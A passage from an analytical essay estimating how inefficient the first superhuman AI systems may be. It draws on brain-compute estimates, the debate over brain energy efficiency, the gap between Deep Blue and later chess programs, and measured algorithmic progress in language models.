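| Physical limits on 20 watts | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ | 0 to 1.8 |

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹. If 10¹⁵ is enough, the data-centre system is at least 5.8 OOMs from the best achievable. But someone who wants to be 90% sure of the bound has to use 10²¹, which is more than the system uses, so the brain then provides no minimum gap. The evidence from the brain therefore makes a gap of several OOMs probable but not certain, even with 300,000 chips. Carlsmith also notes that the experts who were willing to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

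All these numbers describe how much compute is *enough*. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you have only one old bridge to study. You can count its bricks and learn that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a better design would need.

### Copying the algorithm instead of the cells

Steven Byrnes argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He starts from Carlsmith's calculation but takes the low end of most of its inputs: 10¹⁴ synapses, at most 10¹⁴ arriving spikes a second, and one FLOP per spike. That gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He considers this a very conservative upper bound because it is the compute needed to simulate neurons, whereas a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly.

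A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps. Simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies the same numbers would take the laptop thousands of times as much work. Byrnes gives the real example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so in real time on a 3 GHz computer, which is 1,000 times faster, though rougher imitations had run the same games on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that simulating neurons wastes perhaps a factor of 100 in the same way, but admits that he offers no justification for the number.

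An RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one could run an AI as good at science as von Neumann, at human speed, once researchers had spent about three years refining a method that worked. If his upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is right, the data-centre system would be at least 6.8 orders of magnitude from the best achievable.

The weakest part of Byrnes's case is memory. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB, which the card could read 100 times a second. A reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and in 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB. That is more than the card's 24 GB of memory, but he kept his 75%, saying he had already allowed for errors of this kind.

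Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length about the physics of the brain, objected in the comments that GPUs reach their top speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic. Each neuron connects to few of the others, so a GPU would mostly multiply by zero, and imitating the brain's 10¹⁴ operations might take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell adds that a single GPU of 2021 had less than a thousandth of the memory that a brain-sized network needs. About 1,000 GPUs would be needed to hold the network, although they could run 1,000 copies of it at once. If he is right, the smallest machine that can run a brain-like mind is only 2.5 OOMs smaller than a data centre of 300,000 chips. The gap per unit of work is still about 5.5 OOMs, but only if all the copies are useful.

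Byrnes answers that if the brain used so many synapses to save computation, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than a language model does. By his rough estimate, the brain's language areas use about 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds a thought takes, while a comparable step of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, uses 3 × 10¹¹. On these numbers, GPT-3 is ten times as efficient. The comparison treats one step of GPT-3 as equivalent to a thought, which is hard to defend precisely, but it is a reason to doubt that current models are enormously wasteful *when running*.

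### The compute and data of a human lifetime

The brain also gives a bound on training compute, because people learn what they know within a lifetime. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. With Carlsmith's range for the brain, the total is between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. Cannell makes the same calculation in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) and gets 10²³ to 10²⁵.

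GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, or a third of a human lifetime at the central figure. Cannell estimated that GPT-4, one of the largest general models when he wrote, took perhaps 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten lifetimes. Neither model could do everything that an educated adult can, so the gap at equal ability is larger than these ratios, but nobody knows how much larger. A 100-day run on Colossus at full speed would use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 5,000 lifetimes. If the first superhuman system needed such a run, its training would use at least 3.7 OOMs more compute than the best achievable training at the central figure for the brain, and at least 1.7 OOMs more at the top of the range.

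Counting only FLOP, however, understates how much compute the brain uses, because the brain stores information in the same synapses that do the computing. Cannell estimates that a lifetime of learning involves 10²³ to 10²⁵ bytes of memory traffic, against about 10²² for training GPT-4. So a brain may learn with less arithmetic than a large model but with ten to a thousand times as much memory traffic, which is the more demanding of the two on current chips.

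People have a much clearer advantage in how little data they need. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 150 million in twenty years. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell suggests that GPT-4 may have trained on 1,000 lifetimes of experience, at 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per lifetime. That makes 10 trillion tokens, about 70,000 times what the child hears. Cannell's own ratio is only 1,000 because he counts ten tokens of thought per second of life instead of the words a person hears. Neither ratio includes what the child learns by looking and touching, or accounts for GPT-4 knowing far more about far more subjects than any adult.

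The brain could learn from much less data without using less compute, so its advantage in data doesn't show that its learning algorithm is thousands of times better. Cannell points out that the same compute can train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of data, or a model a hundred times smaller for far longer. Developers have plenty of text and too little memory, so they choose the small model. Animals can grow synapses easily but don't live long, so evolution favored a large network.

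Byrnes reports a stronger version of this argument from the researcher Carl Shulman. If the brain followed the rules that developers use to balance a model's size against its data, a network of its size should learn for millions of years, far longer than people live. Children would then need little data mainly because their brains are big, so this would not be evidence about the efficiency gap. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation, partly because he expects the brain's learning algorithm to be too different from current ones for the same rules to apply.

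### What evolution had already done

Many people object to counting only the compute of one lifetime, because brains had been evolving for about half a billion years before humans existed. On this view, a child's learning might be only the last stage of a vast training run, and 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out nearly all of the compute.

One reply is that the genome is too small to pass on much training. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 750 MB. Even if all of it described the brain, that would be about one bit for every 16,000 synapses. GPT-3's parameters take up 700 GB in a standard format, almost a thousand times as much. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a finished network, only instincts, a plan for how the parts of the brain connect, and rules for learning. Byrnes accepts that some of this is finely tuned, but expects that a small team of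 programmers could find good enough settings by trial and error.

The size of the genome limits how much information a child inherits, but not how hard that information was to find. A good learning algorithm might fit on one page and still take centuries to discover. The efficiency gap compares the compute that two methods use once somebody has them, so it leaves out the compute used to find them. Developers don't count their failed experiments in the training compute of the model that finally works, and evolution's failures likewise don't belong in the child's 10²⁴ FLOP.

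The objection still applies to the word "achievable". If only a search on the scale of evolution could find the brain's algorithm, engineers might never match it, and then the brain wouldn't show what they can achieve. The small genome also matters here because it limits how intricate the algorithm can be, which makes the search look less hopeless but doesn't show that it is easy.

### Using the brain to forecast the first system

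Some forecasters have instead used these figures to predict how much compute the first human-level AI will take. The best-known attempt is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which used several "biological anchors". Under her lifetime anchor, training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while a child grows up. Under her evolution anchor, it takes as much as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed. Other anchors lie between these two and start from the size of a neural network comparable to the brain. Yudkowsky recalls a calculation from about 2006 that put evolution's total at some 10⁴³ operations, or 19 OOMs more than one lifetime.

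Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the whole approach in an imaginary dialogue. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted strong AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed by then, but strong AI did not appear.

Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy with power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction would be absurd because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they also use computation very differently, and that predicting AI's arrival from the brain's computation sounds more sensible only because people know less about how brains and chips compute.

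He adds that the compute needed for AI falls as people learn more about building it. The total compute used by evolution was bound to be an overestimate, because anyone could have expected researchers to find a method that needs less compute than re-running natural selection. Cotra's model did include progress in algorithms, with the compute needed halving every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that this would make the methods of 2021 only about fifty times as efficient as those of 2006. If so, researchers should have been able to reproduce any AI system of 2021 using techniques from before deep learning and fifty times the compute, which he did not believe.

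This is an argument against using C_brain to predict C_first, the compute that the first system uses, but not against using the brain as an upper bound on C_best. In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky repeats his 2008 view that C_best is below C_brain and says that he is confident of it. If C_first is as unpredictable as he thinks, a large efficiency gap is quite possible, but forecasters won't know C_first until the first system exists and they can measure its compute.

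He is confident of this partly because neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person perceives or recognizes at a glance must take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another, and a fast sequential machine can always imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. Some tasks should therefore take far fewer operations on a chip than in the brain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell replies that a modern chip has almost 100 billion transistors, and a purely sequential program leaves nearly all of them idle. Both arguments can be right, because a sequential program can need fewer operations than a parallel one and still take longer on the same chip.

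### Is the brain itself close to a limit?

If the brain is near the best that anyone could build, an AI that matches it will have little left to gain. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* makes this argument about hardware. If the brain is already near the practical limits of physics, merely matching it will require "using up most of the optimizational slack". If the brain were 6 orders of magnitude from those limits, computers could still improve about a millionfold after matching it.

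Cannell starts from Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. He argues that this minimum holds only for a bit that is wrong half the time, and that a reliable bit needs closer to 1 electronvolt. Wires lose a similar amount for every nanometre a signal travels, so the brain's wiring should need up to about 1 watt. He also treats each synapse as a small multiplier that works by moving charged particles. Multiplying with 8-bit precision takes around 100,000 of these particles, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. Since he puts the brain's actual power at about 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within roughly one order of magnitude of the limit for its size.

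Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before they can fire again, which seems a wasteful way to send a signal. To check this figure, Cannell calculates in his second reply that a brain performing 10¹⁴ operations per second on 10 watts uses 10⁻¹³ joules for each, and that a millionth of that is about 1 electronvolt. He thinks no conventional device could reliably do a synapse's work with so little energy.

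A pseudonymous writer, DaemonicSigil, answered Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Representing a bit more reliably does take more energy, but a computer can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication can also be done digitally instead of by moving crowds of particles. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method. Physics also sets no minimum energy for moving information. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. DaemonicSigil concluded that Cannell had presented the limits of present engineering as limits of thermodynamics.

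Cannell conceded in the comments that he should say "limits for conventional computation", but maintained that almost nobody is working on the reversible computers that could go beyond those limits. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) also found DaemonicSigil's reply unconvincing, because it seemed to depend on such exotic machines.

Physicists whom Carlsmith consulted expressed different but compatible views on how efficient the brain is. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert thought that the brain uses so much energy that we should presume evolution has highly optimized it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. Both could be right, because evolution may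 have made neurons about as efficient as living cells can be, while much more efficient devices remain possible in other materials.

### Energy per operation and number of operations

The energy that a task takes is the number of operations multiplied by the energy of each:

energy = N × e.

The claim that the first superhuman systems will be far from optimal is about N. A person who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time performs 99 additions. A person who knows the formula adds 1 to 100, multiplies the result by 100, and halves the product, which takes three operations. The formula cuts N by a factor of 33 but doesn't change e, since both people have the same kind of neurons.

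Cannell's calculations and Yudkowsky's figure of half a million are both about e. The brain might perform a million times more operations than it needs to even if Cannell is right about the physics, and it might run a perfect algorithm on wasteful cells even if Yudkowsky is right. One commenter on DaemonicSigil's post made this point against Cannell, writing that Yudkowsky does not believe an AI could improve the thermodynamic efficiency of its hardware by rewriting its code. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* similarly thought that rapid progress would begin with algorithms as capable as the brain's, not with hardware as efficient as the brain.

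Both writers have less to offer on N. Yudkowsky asserts that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient, which would put it at least 2 OOMs from the best possible. He argues that evolution is rarely efficient at complicated things it has only recently begun to do, but he gives no calculation.

Cannell argues that evolution explored possible brain designs for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar ones in distant lineages. Researchers then found the same kind of solution again in neural networks, so he thinks it unlikely that a radically better one remains to be found. He also points out that he predicted the success of large neural networks. But he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware. Its clear weakness is that every one of those lineages had to build its brain from neurons, feed it, and train it within one animal's life.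 This convergence is good evidence about the best design under those conditions, but much weaker evidence about the best design for machines that can take a billion steps in sequence and copy what they have learned.

Byrnes is closer to Cannell on this question. He expects that leaving out functions such as smell would reduce the compute needed by perhaps a factor of two, and he usually finds the brain's design better than the alternatives people propose. He is less sure how much would change if the same algorithm ran on silicon instead of neurons. The cerebellum, for instance, contains a large share of the brain's neurons, and he thinks it is mostly a workaround for how slowly nerve signals travel. He also expects a larger but uncertain saving from a design suited to science, because humans have hardly evolved since science began.

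If Cannell is also right about the number of operations, C_best is about equal to C_brain. A system that uses 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s to do what a brain does with 10¹⁵ would then still be 5.8 OOMs from the best achievable, because the brain's efficiency limits only how far algorithms can improve on the brain. Cannell expects little room for improvement because he also expects the first human-level systems to need about as much compute as a brain. He estimates that they will take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train on graphics processors, only about ten times his figure for a human lifetime. If the first system instead needs a whole data centre to do one expert's work, his view of the brain implies that its algorithms are very inefficient.

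## How inefficient were the first programs that beat people at chess and Go?

In May 1997, an IBM supercomputer called Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. It was only slightly stronger than the best human player and needed a very large machine, so it resembles the imagined data-centre system. Programmers have since spent decades finding ways to play equally well with less computing power, so chess is the closest thing to a completed test of the claim.

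### What Deep Blue computed

Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors controlling 480 chips that could only play chess. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, reports in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999) that the machine examined about 200 million positions per second, or close to 40 billion per move. He estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position, so Deep Blue did the equivalent of up to about 8 trillion instructions per second. Hans Moravec's estimate was lower, at 1 to 3 trillion.

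IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the machine's speed as 11.38 billion FLOP/s. That figure presumably counts only the ordinary processors, which handled less than 1% of the positions. A comparison in FLOP would miss nearly all of the machine's work, so the comparisons below use instructions and positions.

A chess program looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. The simplest program examines every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. Deep Blue used an old method called alpha-beta pruning, which skips most of them. If one reply shows that a move loses the queen, the program can reject the move without examining the other replies. When the program tries good moves first, the method lets it look about twice as far ahead for the same work. Hsu calculated that for a program examining 40 billion positions per move, this reduces the work by up to a factor of 40 billion.

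Deep Blue may therefore have been about 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than the simplest program of its kind. Someone who looked only at this progress might have concluded that little further improvement was possible.

Hsu's team didn't try to make the machine as efficient as they could. He thought that more work on the software would have made it two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead. Kasparov had found the weaknesses of an earlier Deep Blue in 1996 and won the last two games of that match easily. Hsu also spent little time optimizing the chips' speed because it was already adequate. As the first premise of the argument predicts, the designers stopped improving efficiency once they had enough speed to win. But the waste they knew about was at most 0.6 OOMs, and they had no way of knowing about the rest.

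### Running a modern program slowly

Players' strength is usually measured on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2,850. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) slowed down Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that was one of the strongest in the world, to find out how little computing power a better program needs to reach that rating.

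He did this twice. In the first version, from August 2020, he limited how many positions Stockfish could search and had it play about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older programs. He then used published benchmarks to convert the search limits into instructions per second. Stockfish needed 68 million instructions per second to match Kasparov's rating. A 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor sold in 1994, performs about 70 million. On this estimate, a home computer with a good enough program could have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue did.

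For the second version, Hippke started from a known rating of 3,302 at 17.5 million positions per move. He had Stockfish play a copy of itself that had half as much time, recorded how many points the copy lost, and halved the time again, twelve times in all.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17,500,000 | 3,302 |
| 1,090,000 | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
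| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

By interpolation between these results, Stockfish needs about 85,000 positions per move to reach Kasparov's rating. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion, or 470,000 times as many, a gap of 5.7 OOMs. A separate series of more than 110,000 games, reported in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, supports the Stockfish figure. In those games, fewer than 100,000 positions per move were enough for Stockfish to beat Fruit, an older program that the author considers equal to a top human player.

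The gap is a little smaller when measured in instructions. Deep Blue's 8 trillion instructions per second is about 114,000 times what the 486 performs, a gap of 5.1 orders of magnitude. Moravec's figures for Deep Blue put the gap at 4.2 to 4.6 orders of magnitude.

Counting positions gives a different answer from counting instructions, partly because programs do different amounts of work on each position. Benchmarks on an old Pentium imply that Stockfish uses about 50,000 instructions per position, against at most 40,000 for Deep Blue, which accounts for 0.1 orders of magnitude of the difference. The other 0.5 comes from a discrepancy between the two experiments. At three minutes per move, a 486 could search about 250,000 positions, three times as many as Stockfish needs according to the second experiment.

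Hippke's dates are less reliable than his position counts. In the second version, he moved the year in which an ordinary computer could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997, and he warned that his matching of speeds to years could be wrong by "a factor of a few". The year also depends heavily on how much time the program has per move. At three minutes per move, searching 85,000 positions requires only about 470 per second, and his list of measured speeds includes a 386 from 1989 that searched 1,000 per second.

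### How much of the machine did Deep Blue need?

Deep Blue was built to win a match, and it may have had much more hardware than it needed. Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, estimated that each of its 480 chips did the work of 25 to 100 billion instructions per second. He thought a single-chip system played like a strong grandmaster, possibly like one of the world's best. The 486 running Stockfish uses only 2.6 to 3.2 OOMs fewer instructions than one chip. The least hardware that could have beaten Kasparov with Deep Blue's methods probably lay between one chip and the whole machine, so the gap in instructions was probably between about 3 and 5 OOMs.

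Hippke estimates 2 to 3 OOMs, or about ten years of hardware progress, because he compares Stockfish with programs that ran on home computers. Those programs didn't reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, on much faster processors than those of 1997. His comparison leaves out Deep Blue's special chips, so it is a better guide to ordinary progress in chess software than to the inefficiency of the first system that beat the champion.

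All of these estimates assume that two programs with the same rating are equally capable. Hippke's slowed Stockfish never played Kasparov, who was very good at finding a computer's weaknesses over several games. Hsu mentions a PC program that beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, 4.5 to 1.5 in fast games but lost to him 1.5 to 0.5 in slower games. A program's rating against other programs may therefore overstate how well it would do in a long match against a champion.

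Games against people provide some evidence. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) reports that a program on a handheld computer scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament that included grandmasters, which corresponds to a rating of 2,938. Pocket Fritz searched around 20,000 positions per second, 10,000 times fewer than Deep Blue, so 4 OOMs of the gap in positions had apparently closed within twelve years. Ten games are too few for a precise rating, and the one opponent whose game ChessBase prints was rated 2,522, far below Kasparov. But the result makes it unlikely that the gap exists only in matches between computers.

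Two possible errors in the slowed-down experiments matter less. The first is that Stockfish had 1 GB of memory, far more than people had in 1994, but changing the amount of memory seems to alter its rating by only a few points. The second is that Stockfish's losses of strength were measured in games against itself, which tend to exaggerate differences. In Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), two versions of Stockfish differ by 631 points when the developers test them against each other, but by only 379 in a list that includes many other programs. If the same exaggeration affects his table, slow copies of Stockfish are stronger than the table shows, and the gap is larger.

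### Better play and cheaper play

The programs that followed Deep Blue also became much stronger, so savings in compute reflect only part of their progress. When Hippke ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against Stockfish on a modern computer, Stockfish won all 1,000 games. That result shows an enormous gain in strength, but not how much compute Rebel would need to catch up.

Hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish that were closer in strength. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. This is an efficiency gain of 1.5 OOMs in eight years, long after programs had passed the human level. A good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over the same period, and Hippke concluded that better algorithms explain 50% to 70% of the improvement in play. He tested only fast games, so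 the share could differ at tournament speeds.

The table of ratings shows why a huge saving in compute can bring only a modest gain in strength. At the slow end, going from 4,300 to 137,000 positions, a factor of 32, adds more than 1,000 points. Going from 137,000 to 17.5 million, a factor of 128, adds only 325, which makes a player clearly stronger, with an expected score of about 87%. If research ability behaves like chess ability, closing an efficiency gap of several orders of magnitude in the first superhuman system might allow many more copies of it, while making each copy only moderately better.

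### Neural networks on very small budgets

Stockfish 8 evaluates positions using rules that people wrote and tuned. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) uses a neural network that learned from games against itself. In the August 2020 tests, Leela reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish needed about half as much compute to reach the same level. Neural programs do even worse on slower machines, and some old computers can't run the larger networks at all.

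This happens because a neural network does a fixed amount of work for each position it evaluates. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small network with 6.3 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A network of this type applies most of its parameters at each of the 64 squares, so evaluating one position takes roughly 800 million operations. A 486 would need about eleven seconds for that, so in three minutes it could examine only about 16 positions with the network, compared with about 250,000 with Stockfish.

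The network uses those few positions much better. In *Leela vs Stockfish*, a post on the forum for Leela's developers, Jon Mike (2019) reported that Leela beat Stockfish 10 by 48.5 to 4.5 when Leela examined one position per move and Stockfish examined 750. Leela looks hundreds of times more efficient when measured by positions examined, but it probably used more operations than Stockfish did. Stockfish also plays weakly when it examines so few positions, since even 4,300 positions gave Stockfish 8 a rating of only 1,903.

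Some researchers have removed the search altogether. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained networks to imitate Stockfish 16's judgements. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2,299, while the version of Stockfish it learned from was rated 2,711.

The network evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best, so the compute per move is that of one evaluation multiplied by the number of legal moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) uses 20 as a typical number. Even if each parameter takes part in just one multiplication and one addition per evaluation, a move takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP. Stockfish 8 needs roughly 2 to 4 billion instructions per move to reach Kasparov's rating, so the network avoids search but doesn't save compute.

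The 2026 system still gains much of its strength from search. It was rated 3,251 when it could make 100,000 searches per move, but only 1,658 without search. Its developers trained it from scratch in two and a half days on one computer with eight graphics processors. None of these newer programs has clearly reduced the compute needed to *play* at Kasparov's level below what Stockfish 8 needed in 2016. They do show that a program can now learn to play very well without people writing down any chess knowledge.

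### Go and other games that programs learned

Go has far more legal moves than chess, and programs didn't beat the leading players until AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, without using human games. OpenAI estimated that AlphaZero, one year later, took one-eighth as much compute to train to AlphaGo Zero's level, an efficiency gain of 0.9 orders of magnitude.

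The estimate for Go is a minimum because it starts from AlphaGo Zero, which already had better methods than the program that beat Lee Sedol, and because it covers only one year. It also concerns training, while the chess figures concern running a finished program. It would therefore be a mistake to add the two kinds of gain together, or to treat the smaller number as evidence that Go programs were nearly optimal.

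OpenAI made a similar improvement to its program for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight each other. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, and three months later a retrained version surpassed the original with a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI suggests that some kinds of AI research advance in two stages. A new ability first takes a great deal of compute, and researchers then greatly reduce the amount needed. The Dota and Go results fit this description well, although both teams had strong reasons to look for savings right after a success that had taken so much compute.

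The table gives the gains at roughly equal ability.

| Comparison | Period | What became cheaper | Gain (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Deep Blue and Stockfish 8 | 1997–2016 | Positions per move | 5.7 |
| All of Deep Blue and Stockfish 8 | 1997–2016 | Instructions per second | 4.2 to 5.1 |
| One Deep Blue chip and Stockfish 8 | 1997–2016 | Instructions per second | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| Deep Blue and Pocket Fritz 4 | 1997–2009 | Positions per second | 4.0 |
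| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 2013–2021 | Compute for equal play | 1.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | One year | Training compute | 0.9 |
| OpenAI Five and its retrained version | Three months | Training compute | 0.7 |

The first chess system to beat the world champion plausibly needed 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more compute than equally strong programs would need within about twenty years. At the upper end, the compute needed halved slightly more often than every fourteen months. These are lower bounds on the gap from the best possible program, because nobody knows how little compute championship chess requires.

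Deep Blue also shows that comparing a program with the brain can reveal little about the program's inefficiency at a narrow task. It ran at 8 trillion operations per second, about a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a whole human brain. A comparison with Kasparov's brain would therefore have set no lower bound on Deep Blue's inefficiency, even though its algorithm was thousands of times or more less efficient than the optimal one.

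### From games to general ability

Chess algorithms may have improved unusually fast. On the highest estimate, they improved by close to one doubling a year, which puts them just below the fastest quarter of the algorithm families in Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*. Nearly half of those families barely improved. Sometimes the first method is already good. For instance, a program that adds two binary numbers has to read every digit at least once, and the method taught in schools does little more than that.

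Heat engines show what it looks like when people know the limit in advance. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T_hot and releases it at T_cold, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most

1 − T_cold / T_hot

of the heat into work. Between boiling water (373 K) and a cool day (288 K), the limit is 23%. If an early engine managed 1%, no inventor could improve it more than 23-fold at those temperatures, or 1.4 OOMs. Hotter steam raises the limit, but even an engine that turned all its heat into work would be only 100 times better than the first. Chess has no known limit of this kind that is of any use. A program must at least look at the 64 squares of the board, but that rules out almost nothing, since Stockfish uses billions of instructions per move.

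Games also make improvements easy to find. Stockfish's developers can test whether a change to the program helps by playing thousands of very fast games. This needs a lot of cheap computing power, so programmers in 1997 might have struggled to confirm that the same changes helped, even if they had thought of them. Researchers can't have a system finish thousands of research projects overnight to test whether a change makes it a better scientist. That is a reason to expect them to close a gap in general ability more slowly, but it doesn't make the gap smaller.

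In a discussion of *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* (2020), a reader objected to drawing general conclusions from efficiency gains on already solved tasks. He argued that once one method works, researchers can tune later ones to the same task, and what they learn may be useless elsewhere. He suggested that a circuit built only to run AlexNet might be 100 or 1,000 times more efficient without making AI better at anything else. The objection applies less to Deep Blue than to image recognition, because Deep Blue's chips were already built for a single game. But Stockfish's efficiency gains do come from its developers knowing exactly what game it will play, and a system that must handle unfamiliar problems can't rely on that.

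A general system also does many kinds of work, and the kind that improves least limits how far its total compute can fall. If a tenth of its compute goes to work that can't be made more efficient, improving everything else can cut the total by at most a factor of ten. For the whole system to become 100,000 times more efficient, as chess programs may have done, such work could use at most 1/100,000 of the first system's compute.

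## How fast has the compute needed for a given ability fallen in language models?

Language models do a far wider range of tasks than chess programs, so their history is better evidence about general systems. Most researchers who have measured the training compute needed for a given ability find that it falls several-fold each year, but their central estimates range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year. They disagree partly because the data are thin and partly because they are measuring different things.

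### Two ways of measuring the fall

The simpler way to measure the fall is to find a later model that matches an earlier one and compare their training compute. OpenAI did this for image recognition by retraining 15 well-known networks. By 2019, the best of them needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed in 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on which performance level researchers choose to match. Early models can reach an easy level with slightly more compute, so later methods seem to have saved little. The saving looks enormous at a very hard level, which an early model might never reach with any realistic amount of compute.

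The other way is to fit one equation to many models of different sizes and dates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured ability by loss, meaning how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, on Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Loss falls in a regular way as developers enlarge the model or give it more text, and researchers call this regularity a scaling law. The study added a term for time:

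L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt).

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate. If a and b are positive, a model built later does better than an earlier one of the same size trained on the same text, as though it were larger and trained on more text. Its effective size doubles every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and its effective data every (β/b) × ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two doubling rates add. For example, if each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

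The researchers compared about 90 versions of this equation by testing how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly three each year. They also found that growth in physical compute contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods did.

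Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since become more doubtful about it. In his essay for Epoch AI, he gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data. He also accepts the economist Parker Whitfill's criticism that the equation wrongly assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill showed that, because of this error, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

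### Estimates from recent models

A model's loss on Wikipedia is a poor guide to whether it can write software or solve a mathematics problem, and the 2024 study deliberately left out everything developers do to a model after its main training. Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) capture more of these abilities and the effects of later training, but models soon get nearly every question right, so no single benchmark is useful for comparing models over many years.

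Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to give 179 models a score on one scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F in a simple way:

C = k × ln F + b.

Here b measures the quality of the methods, and k measures how much a model gains from extra compute. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold each year.

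The estimate is very sensitive to k, which rests on only three families of four models each. The compute needed falls by a factor of 5 a year based on the first family, 4 based on the second and 20 based on the third. Including the uncertainty in each, the factor ranges from 1 to 50. The researchers could not explain why the third family was so different, and they trusted it less.

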